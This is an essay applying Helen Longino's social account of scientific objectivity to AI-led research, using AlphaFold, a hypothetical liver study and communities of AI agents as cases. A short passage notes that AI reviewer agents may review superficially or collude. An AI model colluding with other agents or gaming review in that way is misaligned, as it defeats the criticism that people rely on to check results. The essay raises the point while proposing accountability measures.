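# Longino's conditions for transformative criticism applied to AI-led science

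## Longino's account of objectivity and its four conditions

The philosopher of science Helen Longino holds that objectivity is a property of scientific communities, and that a community has it to the degree that criticism can change what its members believe. She set out this view in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) and reworked it in *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002). The account has four main conditions. A community needs venues for criticism, members who change or defend their claims in response (which Longino calls uptake), and public standards to which critics can appeal. It also needs what she now calls tempered equality of intellectual authority, meaning roughly that every relevant perspective gets a hearing, whatever its holders' wealth or rank. Where these conditions hold, criticism can be transformative, meaning that it can change beliefs, methods and assumptions rather than merely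 be tolerated.

Longino's account belongs to social epistemology, the part of philosophy that studies how knowledge depends on relations between people. She starts with working scientists and a problem about evidence that she thinks no one can solve alone, whereas much of the field starts with a single knower and asks how other people help or mislead that person.

### Underdetermination and background assumptions

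Suppose researchers find that people with more of a certain hormone show more of a certain behaviour, and conclude that the hormone causes the behaviour. Longino points out in *How Values Can Be Good for Science* (2004) that the correlation is evidence for this conclusion only if we assume that hormones regulate the processes in which they occur. A colleague who thinks the hormone merely accompanies the process, or results from it, can accept every measurement and still see no evidence of causation. An experiment that raised the hormone level artificially would help, but interpreting its result would also require assumptions, for instance that an injected dose acts like the body's own hormone.

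For Longino, a background assumption is a belief, often unstated, that makes a piece of data count as evidence for a hypothesis. Underdetermination is the gap between data and hypothesis that only background assumptions can close. Scientific hypotheses are mostly about things that descriptions of the data do not mention. Her examples in *What's Social about Social Epistemology?* (2021), a later restatement of the view, include observable traits and the genes behind them, and changes of position and the forces behind those. Data and hypothesis are described in different terms, so logic alone cannot derive one from the other. This is more specific than the familiar point that no number of white swans proves that all swans are white.

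Two hypotheses may have partly different consequences and still both fit the data researchers have at a given moment. Longino does not need the stronger claim, which some philosophers also call underdetermination, that rival theories can fit all possible data equally well.

Pierre Duhem, the first philosopher of science to raise the problem, was thinking mainly of instruments. An astronomer, for example, has to assume that the telescope transmits light from the sky and does not produce the image itself. Longino extends the point to assumptions about the subject matter, as in the hormone case, where different assumptions can make the same data evidence for quite different claims. One of her examples is the Michelson–Morley experiment, which looked for an effect of the Earth's motion on light. Physicists who believed in an ether, a medium that was supposed to carry light, took the interference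 patterns as evidence that objects moving through it contract in the direction of travel. In relativity theory, which has no ether, the same patterns are what one would expect if light travels at a constant speed.

In *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* (1996), Longino calls the resulting position contextual empiricism. It is empiricist because it holds that observation and experiment provide the grounds for assessing a theory that are hardest to overturn. It is contextual because it holds that what the data are evidence for depends on background assumptions. Conflict with the observations counts against a hypothesis whatever anyone assumes, but agreement with them does not settle which hypothesis to accept.

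Philosophers have often proposed further criteria for choosing between hypotheses that fit the data equally well. Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science, listed accuracy, consistency, simplicity, breadth of scope and fruitfulness. If simplicity were a reliable sign of truth, scientists could choose the simpler hypothesis without relying on their contestable assumptions. Longino doubts that any criterion works like this in every context. "Simple" can mean fewer kinds of entity or lower-order equations, and Kuhn's criteria conflict with one another, particularly accuracy and breadth of scope. She also compares his list with one she draws from feminist writing on the sciences. That list also requires agreement with the data, but it favors novelty over consistency with accepted theory and a variety of basic entities over simplicity. No observation settles which list to use. This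 is a good argument against a universal criterion for choosing between such hypotheses, but a particular community can still prefer simple theories, provided that the preference is itself open to criticism.

### Why objectivity belongs to communities

Prejudice can enter science through a background assumption without anyone cheating. A researcher who finds it natural that biology fixes behaviour will also find it natural that hormones regulate it, and may never notice the assumption. In a passage that Levisohn (2001) quotes, Longino asks what keeps knowledge from becoming "the tool of social and personal interests" if evidence depends on assumptions that can change. Some sociologists of science used the same argument to conclude that truth and good reasons are irrelevant to explaining what scientists accept. Longino concludes only that observation and logic, though they still matter, are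 insufficient without criticism from people with different assumptions.

The hormone study shows why. The researchers do not defend the assumption that hormones regulate behaviour, because they do not see it as an assumption. When a critic who does not share it objects that the behaviour might be raising the hormone level, the researchers have to state what they were relying on. Other people can then examine whether the assumption has held up in other studies and whether it fits accepted theory. The community may drop the assumption, revise it or keep it with better reasons.

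Longino's account therefore treats disagreement differently from most epistemology. Philosophers who start from the individual tend to ask whether a person should hold firm or move towards a colleague's view when that colleague is equally competent and has the same data but disagrees. *What's Social about Social Epistemology?* proposes a third option, which is to find the assumptions that lead the two to interpret the same data differently, since averaging their opinions would leave those assumptions hidden.

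A careful person working alone can think of an objection that nobody has raised, but the assumptions that matter most are the ones that person has no occasion to question. Longino adds that watching for one's own quirks does nothing about values that the whole community holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002, revised 2025) gives her other reason, which is that no higher authority or view from nowhere could decide between basic assumptions once people disagree about them, leaving only the exchange between those who hold them. She therefore makes communities the primary knowers, and an individual's scientific knowledge depends on taking part in a community that criticises well.

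Earlier versions of the idea appear in John Stuart Mill, who argued in 1859 that without contrary opinion people lose the reasons for even their true beliefs, and in Charles Sanders Peirce, who thought only a community of inquirers could attain truth. Karl Popper made criticism central to science, but Longino thinks he wavers between two ideas of it. Sometimes he treats criticism as a matter of logic, of checking whether a theory's consequences contradict the evidence, which any competent reasoner could do. At other times he treats it as something rival scientists do to one another. Longino objects to the purely logical version because of underdetermination. A theory can be connected to the same data in many ways, depending on the assumptions used, and logic does not determine which way is right.

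In Longino's account, social interaction acts as a check on subjective preferences only when the community is organised in the right way, and the four conditions describe that organisation. Longino warns that some kinds of interaction only spread one person's preferences to everybody else. For example, a charismatic laboratory head could talk often with thirty obedient colleagues and never be challenged. Longino therefore claims less for the social nature of inquiry than Levisohn suggests by calling it the "magic bullet" of the account.

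### The four conditions and the failures they guard against

In the 1996 version, lightly compressed, Longino requires the following:

1. There must be publicly recognised forums in which people can criticise evidence, methods, assumptions and reasoning.
2. There must be uptake of criticism. It is not enough for the community to tolerate dissent; its beliefs and theories have to change over time in response to the critical discussion going on within it.
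3. There must be publicly recognised standards for evaluating theories, hypotheses and observational practices. By appealing to them, critics make their criticism relevant to the community's goals.
4. Intellectual authority must be equal. Consensus has to result from critical dialogue among all relevant perspectives, and neither political or economic power nor the exclusion of dissenters may produce it.

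By 2004 Longino was calling the forums "venues" and the equality "tempered", and she allowed that philosophers might eventually settle on a somewhat different list. She held more firmly that something like these conditions must be added to the ordinary norms of method, such as accuracy and consistency.

The requirement of venues guards against criticism that nobody has to answer. A doubt shared only in informal conversation can be sound and still change nothing. The requirement covers criticism of assumptions and reasoning as well as evidence and methods, so a journal that corrects faulty data but never publishes challenges to how its field frames its questions meets it only in part. Scientific communities already have peer review, but Longino does not take its existence as proof that it works.

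The uptake condition guards against a community that hosts its critics and carries on as before. In an example from Miller and Pinto's *Epistemic Equality*, a researcher presents a paper at a conference, meets serious objections that he cannot answer, and then presents exactly the same paper to another audience without mentioning them. The conference gave critics a venue, but their objections had no effect on the paper.

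In *The Fate of Knowledge*, Longino makes uptake a duty on both sides. Advocates of a line of criticism must also "take account of those responses" (quoted by Hicks in *Pernicious diversity, neutrality, and right values*). A critic who keeps repeating an objection and ignores the community's answer also fails the condition, and Longino faults creationists on this ground. Without this requirement, any persistent objector could make any community count as closed to criticism. But the requirement also makes uptake harder to measure. Hicks observes that a study of whether one side of a long technical dispute has really answered the other takes a great deal of time and specialist knowledge, and that whoever comes out badly can challenge how the study defined an answer.

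Longino explicitly gives public standards two functions. They oblige members to attend to criticism that bears on the community's aims, so nobody can dismiss it as a difference of taste. They also limit what members have to attend to, so irrelevant objections do not overwhelm the work. The standards include the aims of research, methodological rules, ethical guidelines and background assumptions that the community openly relies on. Anyone may use them to evaluate the work, including people outside the community who share only some of them. Members can also criticise the standards themselves while holding other standards or goals fixed.

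Anna Leuschner, a philosopher of science, has argued that this account of objectivity is circular. A community must include the relevant perspectives to be objective, but it needs objective standards to identify those perspectives, and it must already be objective to arrive at such standards. Its existing standards can also exclude people who would challenge them. Eigi (2019), in *How to think about shared norms and pluralism without circularity*, replies that people can share norms by treating one another's claims as making a difference and accepting a duty to answer them, even if their beliefs about method differ. Eigi's example is the Arctic Climate Impact Assessment of 2005. Indigenous people contributed knowledge of snow, ice and seasonal weather, and helped to write and review parts of the report, without first learning all of a scientist's methods.

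The reply reduces the circularity, since a community can begin with imperfect standards and let newcomers help improve them. But if members shared only mutual accountability, they would have little basis for deciding which objections they may fairly ignore, which is half the purpose of having standards. A more workable reading keeps both, so that a community has specific standards at any given time and its members are willing to answer people who do not yet accept all of them.

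### From equality to tempered equality

Longino required equality of intellectual authority in her 1990 book and tempered equality in her 2002 book. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Feminist Social Epistemology*, she changed the wording because the members of a scientific community are not all equal in intellectual capacity, but her intent stayed the same. Her 1996 text supports this account. In it she still uses the word "equality", but she already explains that the condition imposes duties of inclusion and does not give everyone equal authority on every matter regardless of training or record.

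Tempered equality allows individuals to differ in authority, so a specialist's word on her own instrument may count for more than a newcomer's. But perspectives still deserve a hearing, and Longino wrote in 2002, in a passage Miller and Pinto quote, that social position or economic power "ought not determine who or what perspectives are taken seriously".

Tempered equality is meant to prevent a consensus that appears to result from argument but really results from something else, such as exclusion or money. In 1990 Longino identified the exclusion of women and members of some racial minorities from scientific education and the professions as a violation. On her account, this exclusion damages the science as well as the people, because it removes critics who might have questioned what everyone else assumed. As examples of the influence of money, Miller and Pinto cite the tobacco companies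 that worked to delay scientific acceptance of the harms of smoking and the oil companies that tried to cast doubt on climate change. They compare tempered equality to the political idea that advantages in one sphere of life should not bring advantages in another, so wealth should not buy credence for a hypothesis.

Readers of Longino differ over who may take part in critical discussion. Miller and Pinto take her only criteria to be intellectual capacity and relevant expertise. They object that any practical test of expertise will rely on credentials, and so favour people who already have status. Their cases include radiologists who dismissed what sheep farmers knew about local soil and grazing when predicting how fallout from the Chernobyl disaster would decay. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading, any perspective has a presumptive capacity to contribute, and its holders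 lose equal standing if they fail to engage with or respond to criticism. The second reading fits the 1996 text better, since Longino speaks there of an indeterminate number of points of view, none of which a community may arbitrarily exclude. Under this reading, the farmers would not have to prove themselves experts before anyone listened to them.

*The Fate of Knowledge* goes further and asks communities to cultivate dissent as well as permit it, by helping alternative points of view develop until they can serve as a source of criticism. One objection is that, if dissent is valuable in itself, a community would have to cultivate racist scientists. Hicks reports that the usual reply appeals to uptake, on the grounds that such researchers have forfeited their standing by failing to address well-known criticisms. Kristina Rolin appeals instead to tempered equality, since racist ideologies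 deny other people intellectual authority because of who they are. Hicks finds the appeal to uptake beside the point because the problem with Nazi science is primarily moral. Hicks may well be right about that, but it is a reason to add a moral constraint to Longino's conditions and does not show that any of them is mistaken as an account of good criticism.

The later book also applied all four conditions to more of the research process. In 1990 Longino emphasized the discussion of background assumptions in finished research. By 2002 she was arguing that observation and reasoning are themselves social. For example, two laboratory partners reading a gene sequence from a gel have to agree on what they see before they can record an observation, and if they disagree they have to work out why. On this view the conditions apply while researchers are producing results, so a community that invited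 criticism only at publication would leave much of the work unexamined.

### Assumptions that everyone shares

A community can satisfy the conditions and still share a false assumption. Criticism exposes an assumption when some member does not hold it, so nobody has reason to challenge one that every member shares. Longino says that such assumptions escape criticism even where the structures for criticism work well, and that good structures may reinforce them. Because members know that their community criticises its ideas, they take an assumption's survival as a sign of strength. If every endocrinologist assumed that hormones regulate, hormone research could have excellent journals and lively conferences without anyone questioning that assumption.

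This is more guarded than Longino's 1996 claim that criticism "in and among communities" meeting the conditions ensures that no assumptions dominate merely because they are common or invisible. Critics inside a uniform community cannot ensure this, so the claim depends mostly on criticism among communities. In 2004 she therefore proposes contact with other communities, or at least openness to criticism from outside, as the remedy.

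Longino's example comes from physical anthropology and the study of primate behaviour. From the 1970s, feminist researchers brought new phenomena and data into these fields and drew new connections between phenomena their colleagues already knew. In Longino's view, this research improved the science because the researchers held different values. But outsiders with the right objection are not always available, since the community that would find an assumption strange may be far away or may not exist yet.

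She therefore separates two senses of justification. A claim is justified in the narrow sense if it survives criticism from all the perspectives available within the community, and in the broad sense if it survives criticism from all perspectives, inside the community and outside it. A real community can achieve narrow justification. Broad justification is better understood as a goal to work towards, because no one can list all existing and future perspectives, so no one can know that a claim has survived criticism from all of them.

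A theory that is justified in the narrow sense for a community today may not be justified there in ten years, when the community's standards have changed or new critics have arrived, and another community with other aims need not accept it at all. Scientists may keep using an assumption that someone has shown to be contingent or weakly supported, unless it conflicts with agreed data or with the community's own goals, values or other assumptions. But in Longino's view, they owe it to the critic to acknowledge that they could have assumed otherwise and to give up their excess confidence in the assumption.

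### When a claim is acceptable in a community

Longino draws these threads together in a definition, which she tucks into an endnote of the 2004 chapter. It concerns some content A, a community C and a time t. A is epistemically acceptable in C at t if:

- data d, which are evident to C at t, support A in the light of certain reasoning and background assumptions;
- this reasoning and these assumptions have survived criticism from as many perspectives as C has available at t; and
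- the discursive structures of C, meaning its arrangements for discussion, satisfy the conditions for effective criticism.

The content can be a theory, a model, a hypothesis or an observation report, so even basic factual claims are subject to the test. Acceptability is always relative to a community and a time, and calling the hormone hypothesis acceptable without specifying both would be incomplete.

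The data have to be evident to the community. Results that a researcher keeps private do not make a claim acceptable to anyone else, however good they are. The definition also includes underdetermination, because data support a claim only in light of reasoning and assumptions.

The clause about survival applies to the reasoning and background assumptions that connect the data to the claim. Repeating the hormone study ten times and finding the same correlation would strengthen the data but would not help satisfy this clause. To satisfy it, someone has to ask whether hormones regulate, and the community has to find an answer.

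A community could more easily meet the requirement of criticism from "as many perspectives as are available" by driving out its dissenters, because fewer perspectives would then be available. The clause about discursive structures prevents this by requiring the community to meet all four conditions. A community that silenced its critics has violated tempered equality, so its claims do not qualify even if they survived the remaining criticism. Acceptability therefore depends on the community as well as the claim. Two communities could hold the same hypothesis with the same data and assumptions, and the hypothesis could be acceptable in only one of them.

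Longino's definition of acceptability does not mention truth. An acceptable claim can turn out false, as claims with impeccable support for their time often do, and a true claim can be unacceptable because nobody has yet examined the reasoning behind it. *What's Social about Social Epistemology?* explains that knowledge requires both that a community accept the content through the right kind of criticism and that the content conform to its object, so Longino does not hold that the world is whatever a community agrees on. Conformity covers several ways of getting something right, including literal truth and the fit of a map to its territory. But scientists have no access to conformity except through observation, reasoning and the criticism of both, so when they ask whether to rely on a result, they can check only its acceptability. They therefore need to know whether a community still meets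 the conditions for effective criticism when AI systems, and the companies that own them, produce much of its work.

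## Whether a good track record could replace criticism

Longino's conditions matter for AI-led science only if such science still needs criticism, and perhaps it doesn't. If an AI system's results are nearly always right, its track record seems reason enough to believe the next one without wasting time on criticism, which is how most people treat pocket calculators.

### The case for relying on reliability

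The best-known theoretical version of this idea is the philosopher Alvin Goldman's reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs, even if the believer does not understand that process. Someone with good eyesight is justified in believing that there is a tree outside the window, even if they know no optics. Goldman later judged social institutions similarly, by how well they lead people to true beliefs. By that standard, it would be acceptable to replace peer review and open debate with a method that does this better.

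Kitcher (2002), in *The Third Way*, a review of Longino's *The Fate of Knowledge*, groups Goldman with "one of my former selves". Both hold that science aims at true statements and that a rule of method is right if following it reliably produces true beliefs. Some of these rules can govern how scientists deal with one another, so this view can include criticism, but only because of its results. Kitcher had gone further in a 1993 book, where, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he proposed that a change of belief is rational if and only if the process behind it has a success ratio at least as high as that of any other process humans have ever used.

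Suppose a chemistry system answers 100,000 questions, and laboratories check every answer and find that 99.9 per cent are right. Unless critics are extraordinarily good at identifying the one wrong answer in a thousand, most of their objections will be mistaken, and a field that acted on those objections would become less accurate. This is a much better argument than saying that computers are clever, and someone who makes it concedes that criticism was useful while people had nothing better.

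Kitcher reads Longino as a kind of reliabilist who broadens the goal from true statements to conformity but still judges methods by whether they reach it. If he were right, her conditions would be just as replaceable as peer review. But *What's Social about Social Epistemology?* makes critical interaction part of what scientific knowledge is, so correct answers that nobody had examined would not count as knowledge. A patient waiting for a vaccine could reasonably accept those answers anyway, so Longino's side needs an argument that does not depend on how "knowledge" is defined.

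### Someone has to establish the reliability

Longino's account supplies an answer, although she did not develop it with AI systems in mind. To find out that the chemistry system is right 99.9 per cent of the time, someone has to choose the questions, decide what counts as a right answer and obtain the right answers independently. They then have to assume that the next question resembles the ones in the test. That last step has the same structure as the hormone case. A perfect record on 100,000 small molecules equally fits both the hypothesis that the system is reliable about all molecules and the hypothesis that it is reliable only about small ones. The record is evidence for the first hypothesis only if we make a background assumption, and people expose bad background assumptions by criticising them.

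A reliabilist can correctly reply that a process may be reliable even if no one has shown that it is, but this doesn't help someone decide whether to rely on the system.

The philosopher Miriam Solomon holds that a scientific community is rational if it selects the theories with the most empirical success, even if none of its members reasons well. Wray (1999), in *A Defense of Longino's Social Epistemology*, objects that scientists could only find out afterwards whether they had met this standard, whereas they can ask today whether they have responded to their critics. The objection is weaker against an AI system with a long record, because its past successes are known before the next decision, but it is as strong as before whenever the next question is of a new kind.

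Wray also answers an objection that would otherwise make Longino's view easy for a reliabilist to reject. Kitcher had argued in the early 1990s that Longino identifies truth with whatever a well-run community accepts. If she did, she could not say that a machine was right and the community wrong. Wray replies that for Longino a community chooses its categories by convention, but once it has chosen them, convention alone no longer determines which description is correct. Frederick Schmitt objected that she calls social influences on science impossible to remove and then tries to remove them. According to Wray, she wants to block only subjective preferences, and to strengthen the influences that make criticism possible.

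Goldman thought it a mistake to require equal intellectual authority, and noted that Longino had quietly limited the requirement to qualified practitioners. Wray answers that its purpose is to stop power or exclusion from producing a consensus. These replies clear up misreadings, but they do not show that criticism is better than a reliable machine. For evidence that some social arrangements are better for inquiry than others, Wray relies on the sociologist Joseph Ben-David, whose work suggests that decentralised academic systems respond better to criticism and innovation than centralised ones. A reliabilist could accept all of this, because the evidence is about the effects of those arrangements.

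### What counts as a success

In 2002 the journal *Philosophy of Science* published Kitcher's review of Longino's book, her review of his *Science, Truth, and Democracy*, and a reply from each. By then Kitcher had given up the idea that science aims at one complete true account of nature. In her review, *Science and the Common Good*, Longino identifies his main change of mind as rejecting any single standard of scientific significance. Both philosophers compare scientific representations to maps. The land determines whether a map is accurate, but people's purposes determine what it must show and how precisely.

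This agreement matters more for AI than anything they still disputed. If purposes set the standard of accuracy, a system has a different success ratio for each way of deciding what to count, and two groups with different purposes can reasonably score the same outputs differently. Anyone who quotes a figure like 99.9 per cent has already chosen what to count, and others can ask why they chose it.

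They still disagreed about whether two good accounts of the same phenomenon can contradict each other. Longino thought they can. Kitcher (2002), in *Reply to Helen Longino*, agrees that scientists often accept conflicting accounts, as when Bohr's model of the atom conflicted with classical electromagnetic theory. But scientists usually treat such a conflict as a reason for more work, and he maintains that all representations that really conform to nature are consistent. He asks her for a clear counterexample. The examples in her book do not seem to qualify, since an ant colony can resemble an organism in some respects and a collection of organisms in others without contradiction. Kitcher's argument is the stronger one here, but criticism is still needed, because a correct account can be partial and its users need to know what it leaves out.

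Kitcher also complains that Longino fails to separate two reasons for letting more people into science. The first, which he calls the Millian problem after John Stuart Mill, is that a community can miss the correct hypothesis because it has excluded the people who would have thought of it. Like Longino, he points to primatology. Studies of dominance had concentrated on aggression between males until women in the field showed that apparently subordinate males could reproduce successfully by making friends with females. The second is the interest problem, where accepted results are correct but serve only some people's concerns. Kitcher's example is medical research, in which about 10 per cent of resources go to the diseases that make up 90 per cent of the burden.

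An AI system could in principle solve the Millian problem by proposing a hypothesis that nobody in the field had considered. But no level of accuracy would solve the interest problem, because the system's answers could all be correct and still concern hair loss when most people would have preferred a tuberculosis vaccine. Kitcher blames markets for such priorities. When Longino asked how privately funded research could fit his democratic ideal, he answered that people should strenuously resist the trend towards private funding.

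### AlphaFold and the trilemma

AlphaFold is probably the best real case for trusting a track record. This Google DeepMind system predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. By 2020 the Protein Data Bank, the main public collection, held about 170,000 structures, most of them from slow and costly experiments. By 2024 AlphaFold had predicted over 200 million. Researchers generally use these predictions without testing them. In drug discovery, for example, they may use other software to generate molecules that suit a predicted structure, then test the most promising molecules in a laboratory without testing the structure itself.

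The philosopher Inkeri Koskinen has argued that opaque systems create a special problem. When scientists cannot follow a piece of work, they trust a colleague who can, but nobody understands everything a neural network learns in training. Ortmann's *Of opaque oracles* (2025) offers AlphaFold 2 as a counterexample and argues that scientists can depend on an opaque system if they have established that it is reliable.

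Zakharova (2024), in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (revised 2025), thinks that reliability leaves a puzzle, and presents it as a trilemma. Each of these claims is plausible, but they cannot all be true:

1. AlphaFold can produce scientific knowledge.
2. A prediction that nobody has confirmed is not scientific knowledge unless it follows in an appropriate way from theories, laws or mechanisms that are.
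3. Scientific knowledge cannot be strongly opaque, meaning that no human knows it or has any way of accessing it.

The conflict arises because scientists have no general theory of protein folding from which to derive the shapes. If AlphaFold has learned a principle, it is in the network's parameters, where nobody can read it. In that case, the predictions can be knowledge only if the unreadable principle is knowledge too.

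Zakharova accepts this and rejects the ban on opaque knowledge. Scientists use predicted protein structures in the same role as measured ones, and astronomers had arguably discovered Neptune by calculation before anyone saw it. But a good track record alone is not enough for knowledge. Someone who holds one of a million lottery tickets does not know that it will lose, even though it very probably will. Similarly, a "science guru" who kept correctly predicting Nobel-worthy discoveries would not have scientific knowledge of them just because the predictions were right. Astronomers do know that Halley's comet will return in 2061, because their theory implies it. Zakharova therefore supposes that AlphaFold embodies a principle of protein folding.

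Zakharova draws on the philosopher Alexander Bird to explain how science can know a principle that no scientist knows. According to Bird, something is part of scientific knowledge if it can be stated as a proposition, if there are mechanisms for filtering out falsehoods, and if it feeds into further research or action. Zakharova goes further than Bird by dropping any requirement that humans have access to the knowledge. If a machine wrote a paper, another reviewed it and others drew inferences from it, the paper could contain knowledge that no person had read.

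The lottery comparison is weaker than it looks because every ticket has the same odds, whereas AlphaFold's prediction depends on the particular protein's sequence. The hidden principle is the larger difficulty. Zakharova grants it for the sake of argument but leaves open whether AlphaFold relies on shortcuts that have little to do with how proteins fold. Zakharova also considers the more modest position that an unconfirmed prediction can be knowledge if it comes from enough data by methods that filter out falsehoods. Zakharova rejects this position because it shows only that the outputs are reliable.

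A biologist using the structures needs only an argument from AlphaFold's track record: AlphaFold has been accurate on certain tests, this protein resembles the proteins in those tests, and so the prediction is probably accurate. This argument fits Longino's definition of acceptability better than one that relies on a principle no one can state, because the definition requires the reasoning between data and claim to have survived criticism. People can criticise the argument from track record, since its data and main assumption are public.

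The tests exist because a community built them. Since 1994 structural biologists have run a contest called CASP, in which teams predict structures that experimenters have worked out but not yet published, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the measurements. CASP's main score counts how many points along a protein's backbone a prediction places close to their measured positions. A high score does not guarantee that the side chains lining one small pocket are right, and a drug designer may care more about those. Zakharova cites published CASP assessments as part of the filter for falsehoods. Some structural biologists, including Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues, still describe the predictions as valuable hypotheses that do not replace experiments.

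Song, in *Examining the Reliability of AI Predictive Knowledge*, goes further and attributes AlphaFold's reliability to its ties to other scientific products and to the scientific community, rather than to a match between its results and their objects. This seems to confuse reliability with the evidence for it. The community's work explains how anyone knows that the predictions are reliable, but a prediction is accurate only if the protein has the predicted shape.

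### Whether correct answers are enough

Both sides so far have assumed that science aims at correct answers, and they disagree about how to get them. In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) argue that human understanding of the world is another indispensable aim. They imagine an oracle that answers every question correctly but never explains its answers. They say that people should use its vaccines, but that in a world that relied on the oracle, nobody could explain why a vaccine worked or carry on with science if the oracle disappeared.

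They use "understanding" to mean something that a community holds and passes on to new members. It includes being able to explain claims and their limits, to challenge them and reject them if necessary, and to keep the skills for doing this without depending on one particular AI system. They reply to Ortmann that reliability may suffice for knowledge but not for understanding. When a physicist relies on a chemist, there is still someone who understands the claim and whom others can question, but there may be no such person when everyone relies on an unexplained output.

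One objection is that people could die while scientists worked on understanding a cure they already had. Heidari and Mohseni would let doctors use the cure without a complete explanation, as they did with general anaesthesia for more than a century and still do with lithium. Papers would label such a finding "verified" but not yet "understood", and anyone whose later argument relied on it would have to say so. In exceptional emergencies, researchers could even skip the work of understanding, if the people affected or their representatives agreed democratically and openly. Heidari and Mohseni admit that resources spent on explaining what already works can't be spent on finding new things.

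One can believe everything the oracle says and still regret not knowing why it is true. Heidari and Mohseni's second argument, however, does bear on belief. A system that has been accurate so far may fail in new domains, and confirming that it hasn't requires people with enough understanding to make a check that doesn't rely entirely on the system. Their own medical examples show that this understanding can be quite limited. A clinical trial can establish that a drug works when nobody knows how it works, but someone must know how to run the trial. If AlphaFold's success led universities to stop training people to determine protein structures experimentally, biologists would eventually be unable to test its successors, and the old record would become less informative every year.

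### Where a record comes closest to sufficing

A track record comes closest to being enough when a system produces many claims of the same kind and researchers can check a fair sample of them by an independent method. It helps if researchers agree on what counts as a right answer, and if errors are found quickly and do little harm. A good example is the predicted structure of a stable protein much like those in the Protein Data Bank, at least when a chemist uses it only to choose which molecules to test. The chemist does not need to debate that particular structure, but someone must still be free to challenge the tests of the system's accuracy, and be heard when they point out that a new group of proteins is unlike any the tests included. Machine-checked proofs are a separate case, because a program checks each one and nobody has to infer its correctness from the prover's record.

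A system's track record is much weaker support for a new claim when that claim is of a different kind from those it got right before. Even if a system had correctly predicted people's hormone levels and behaviour a million times, its record would be little help in deciding whether the hormone causes the behaviour. Repeating the hormone study would not settle that question either.

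## Deciding who belongs to the community being judged

Longino defines a claim's acceptability relative to a particular community at a particular time, so anyone applying her conditions has to say which community they are judging. This used to be easy because nobody considered laboratory instruments members of the community. Now that AI systems write and review papers, the evaluator has to decide whether to count them as members, and that decision can affect whether the community meets her conditions.

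Suppose a university team reports that a new drug reduces scarring of the liver. An outside company's image classifier scored the scarring on 40,000 tissue slides. An AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision) chose the statistical analysis and drafted the paper. Two more agents reviewed the draft and found an error, which the first agent fixed. A professor then read the paper and signed it. The claim has already survived some criticism from within the community if the agents belong to it, but if only the people do, just one member has read the paper and none has criticised it.

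### Three places to draw the line

The most conservative choice is to count only human scientists and treat AI as their instrument. In *Why Are Human Epistemic Agents Not Displaced in Machine Learning Scientific Inquiries?*, Styger, de Heer Kloots and colleagues (2026) defend a version of this choice. They start from the philosopher Luciano Floridi's scheme, which sorts technologies by what they stand between. Sunglasses stand between a person and nature, and a screwdriver stands between a person and a screw, itself a technology. Some technologies stand between two other technologies, so that people seem to have no role. Styger and colleagues argue that machine learning in science gives this impression only when we look solely at its outputs. People still create the models, test them and interpret what they produce, and in their view scientists cannot outsource these tasks to machine learning.

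That last claim no longer holds everywhere. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, cites systems that generate and test hypotheses, operate scientific instruments and evaluate papers. But one can still count only the human scientists as members of the community, because a system can do most of the work without belonging to it.

If only humans count as members of the community, uptake is clearly the professor's job, and he or she has to respond to critics of the liver paper as with any other paper. Tempered equality raises only its usual questions about people, and nobody can make the community look more diverse by counting ten copies of a model as ten perspectives. Venues become harder to maintain, since people have to criticise everything the machines produce. Uptake also gets harder, because a critic may ask why the classifier gave a slide a certain score and the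 professor may not know. The classifier may rely on an assumption about what scarring looks like that no member of the community has held.

A mixed community also includes AI systems that make and answer criticism. Including them greatly increases the amount of criticism, and an AI system might question an assumption that every human in the field shares, which is the case Longino's conditions handle worst. But it also makes it harder to tell how many perspectives the community contains. Törnberg points out that nominally independent agents may share underlying models, training data and systematic errors, so their agreement may be weak evidence. The community also has to decide how much authority its AI members have and what counts as uptake of criticism by one of them, since the agent that fixed the statistics in the liver paper may make the same mistake in the next paper, and so may every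 copy of it.

The third option is a population of agents with no humans in the exchange. Some conditions look easier to meet here. Software can log every objection and reply, so outsiders can observe uptake directly. Agents can keep replicating published results, and the record can link each correction to later work that relied on the faulty finding. The standards can be explicit rules, and researchers can run matched populations of agents under different rules to see which work best. Törnberg, who runs an experimental journal for such agents, proposes experiments of this kind because nobody yet understands well how agents respond to incentives or develop habits of their own.

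Other conditions become harder to meet. Human science relies on people having lasting identities and reputations to protect, whereas an operator can copy, replace or reconfigure an agent. If agents earn the right to publish by reviewing, they may review superficially or collude. In formal models, more communication can make a community agree too early. Törnberg therefore proposes that people set the agents' goals and decide which risks are acceptable, and that an identifiable person or organisation be accountable for each agent, with records of what it did and which model it used.

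A community of agents would also have trouble passing its conclusions on to others. The liver claim could meet Longino's definition of acceptability among agents but not among liver specialists who have seen neither the data nor the arguments. The specialists could rely on the agents' track record, but they could not count the agents' criticism as their own.

### Koskinen's argument

Defining the community in either of the broader ways assumes that an AI system can be a party to criticism. The best-known argument against this assumption is in Koskinen's *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* (2023), and it is also a problem for people who treat AI as a mere instrument.

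Her argument starts with how research teams divide their labour, which often leaves no member able to vouch for the whole result. A clinician on the liver study may lack the expertise to check the statistics and have to accept a colleague's word for them. Many philosophers have concluded that modern science is impossible without trust.

Koskinen distinguishes trust from mere reliance, such as relying on a rope, because only a person can betray someone's trust. Scientists need to trust one another in this sense because colleagues could fake data or steal ideas, and because they make value judgements that others cannot easily inspect, such as how to trade off different risks of error. Peer review, training and record-keeping reduce the need for trust but don't remove it, since someone has to trust the reviewers. So the people in these networks must be able to take responsibility for what they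 do.

Ordinary instruments fit this picture. Someone who crosses a bridge trusts the engineers who built it, and a scientist who doesn't understand a scanner can trust the people who do. Neural networks don't fit, because they are what the philosopher Paul Humphreys called essentially opaque: no human, including their developers, can ever know everything that matters to how they reach a result. In one of Koskinen's examples, researchers designed a small colourful patch that made image classifiers report a toaster when it was placed in almost any scene, and it wasn't entirely clear why. A scientist would notice if a classifier called a seagull a toaster, but could easily miss a subtler error.

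Koskinen concludes that the chain of trust breaks because the AI system is not the kind of agent that can take responsibility, and nobody else understands it well enough to take full, informed responsibility for it.

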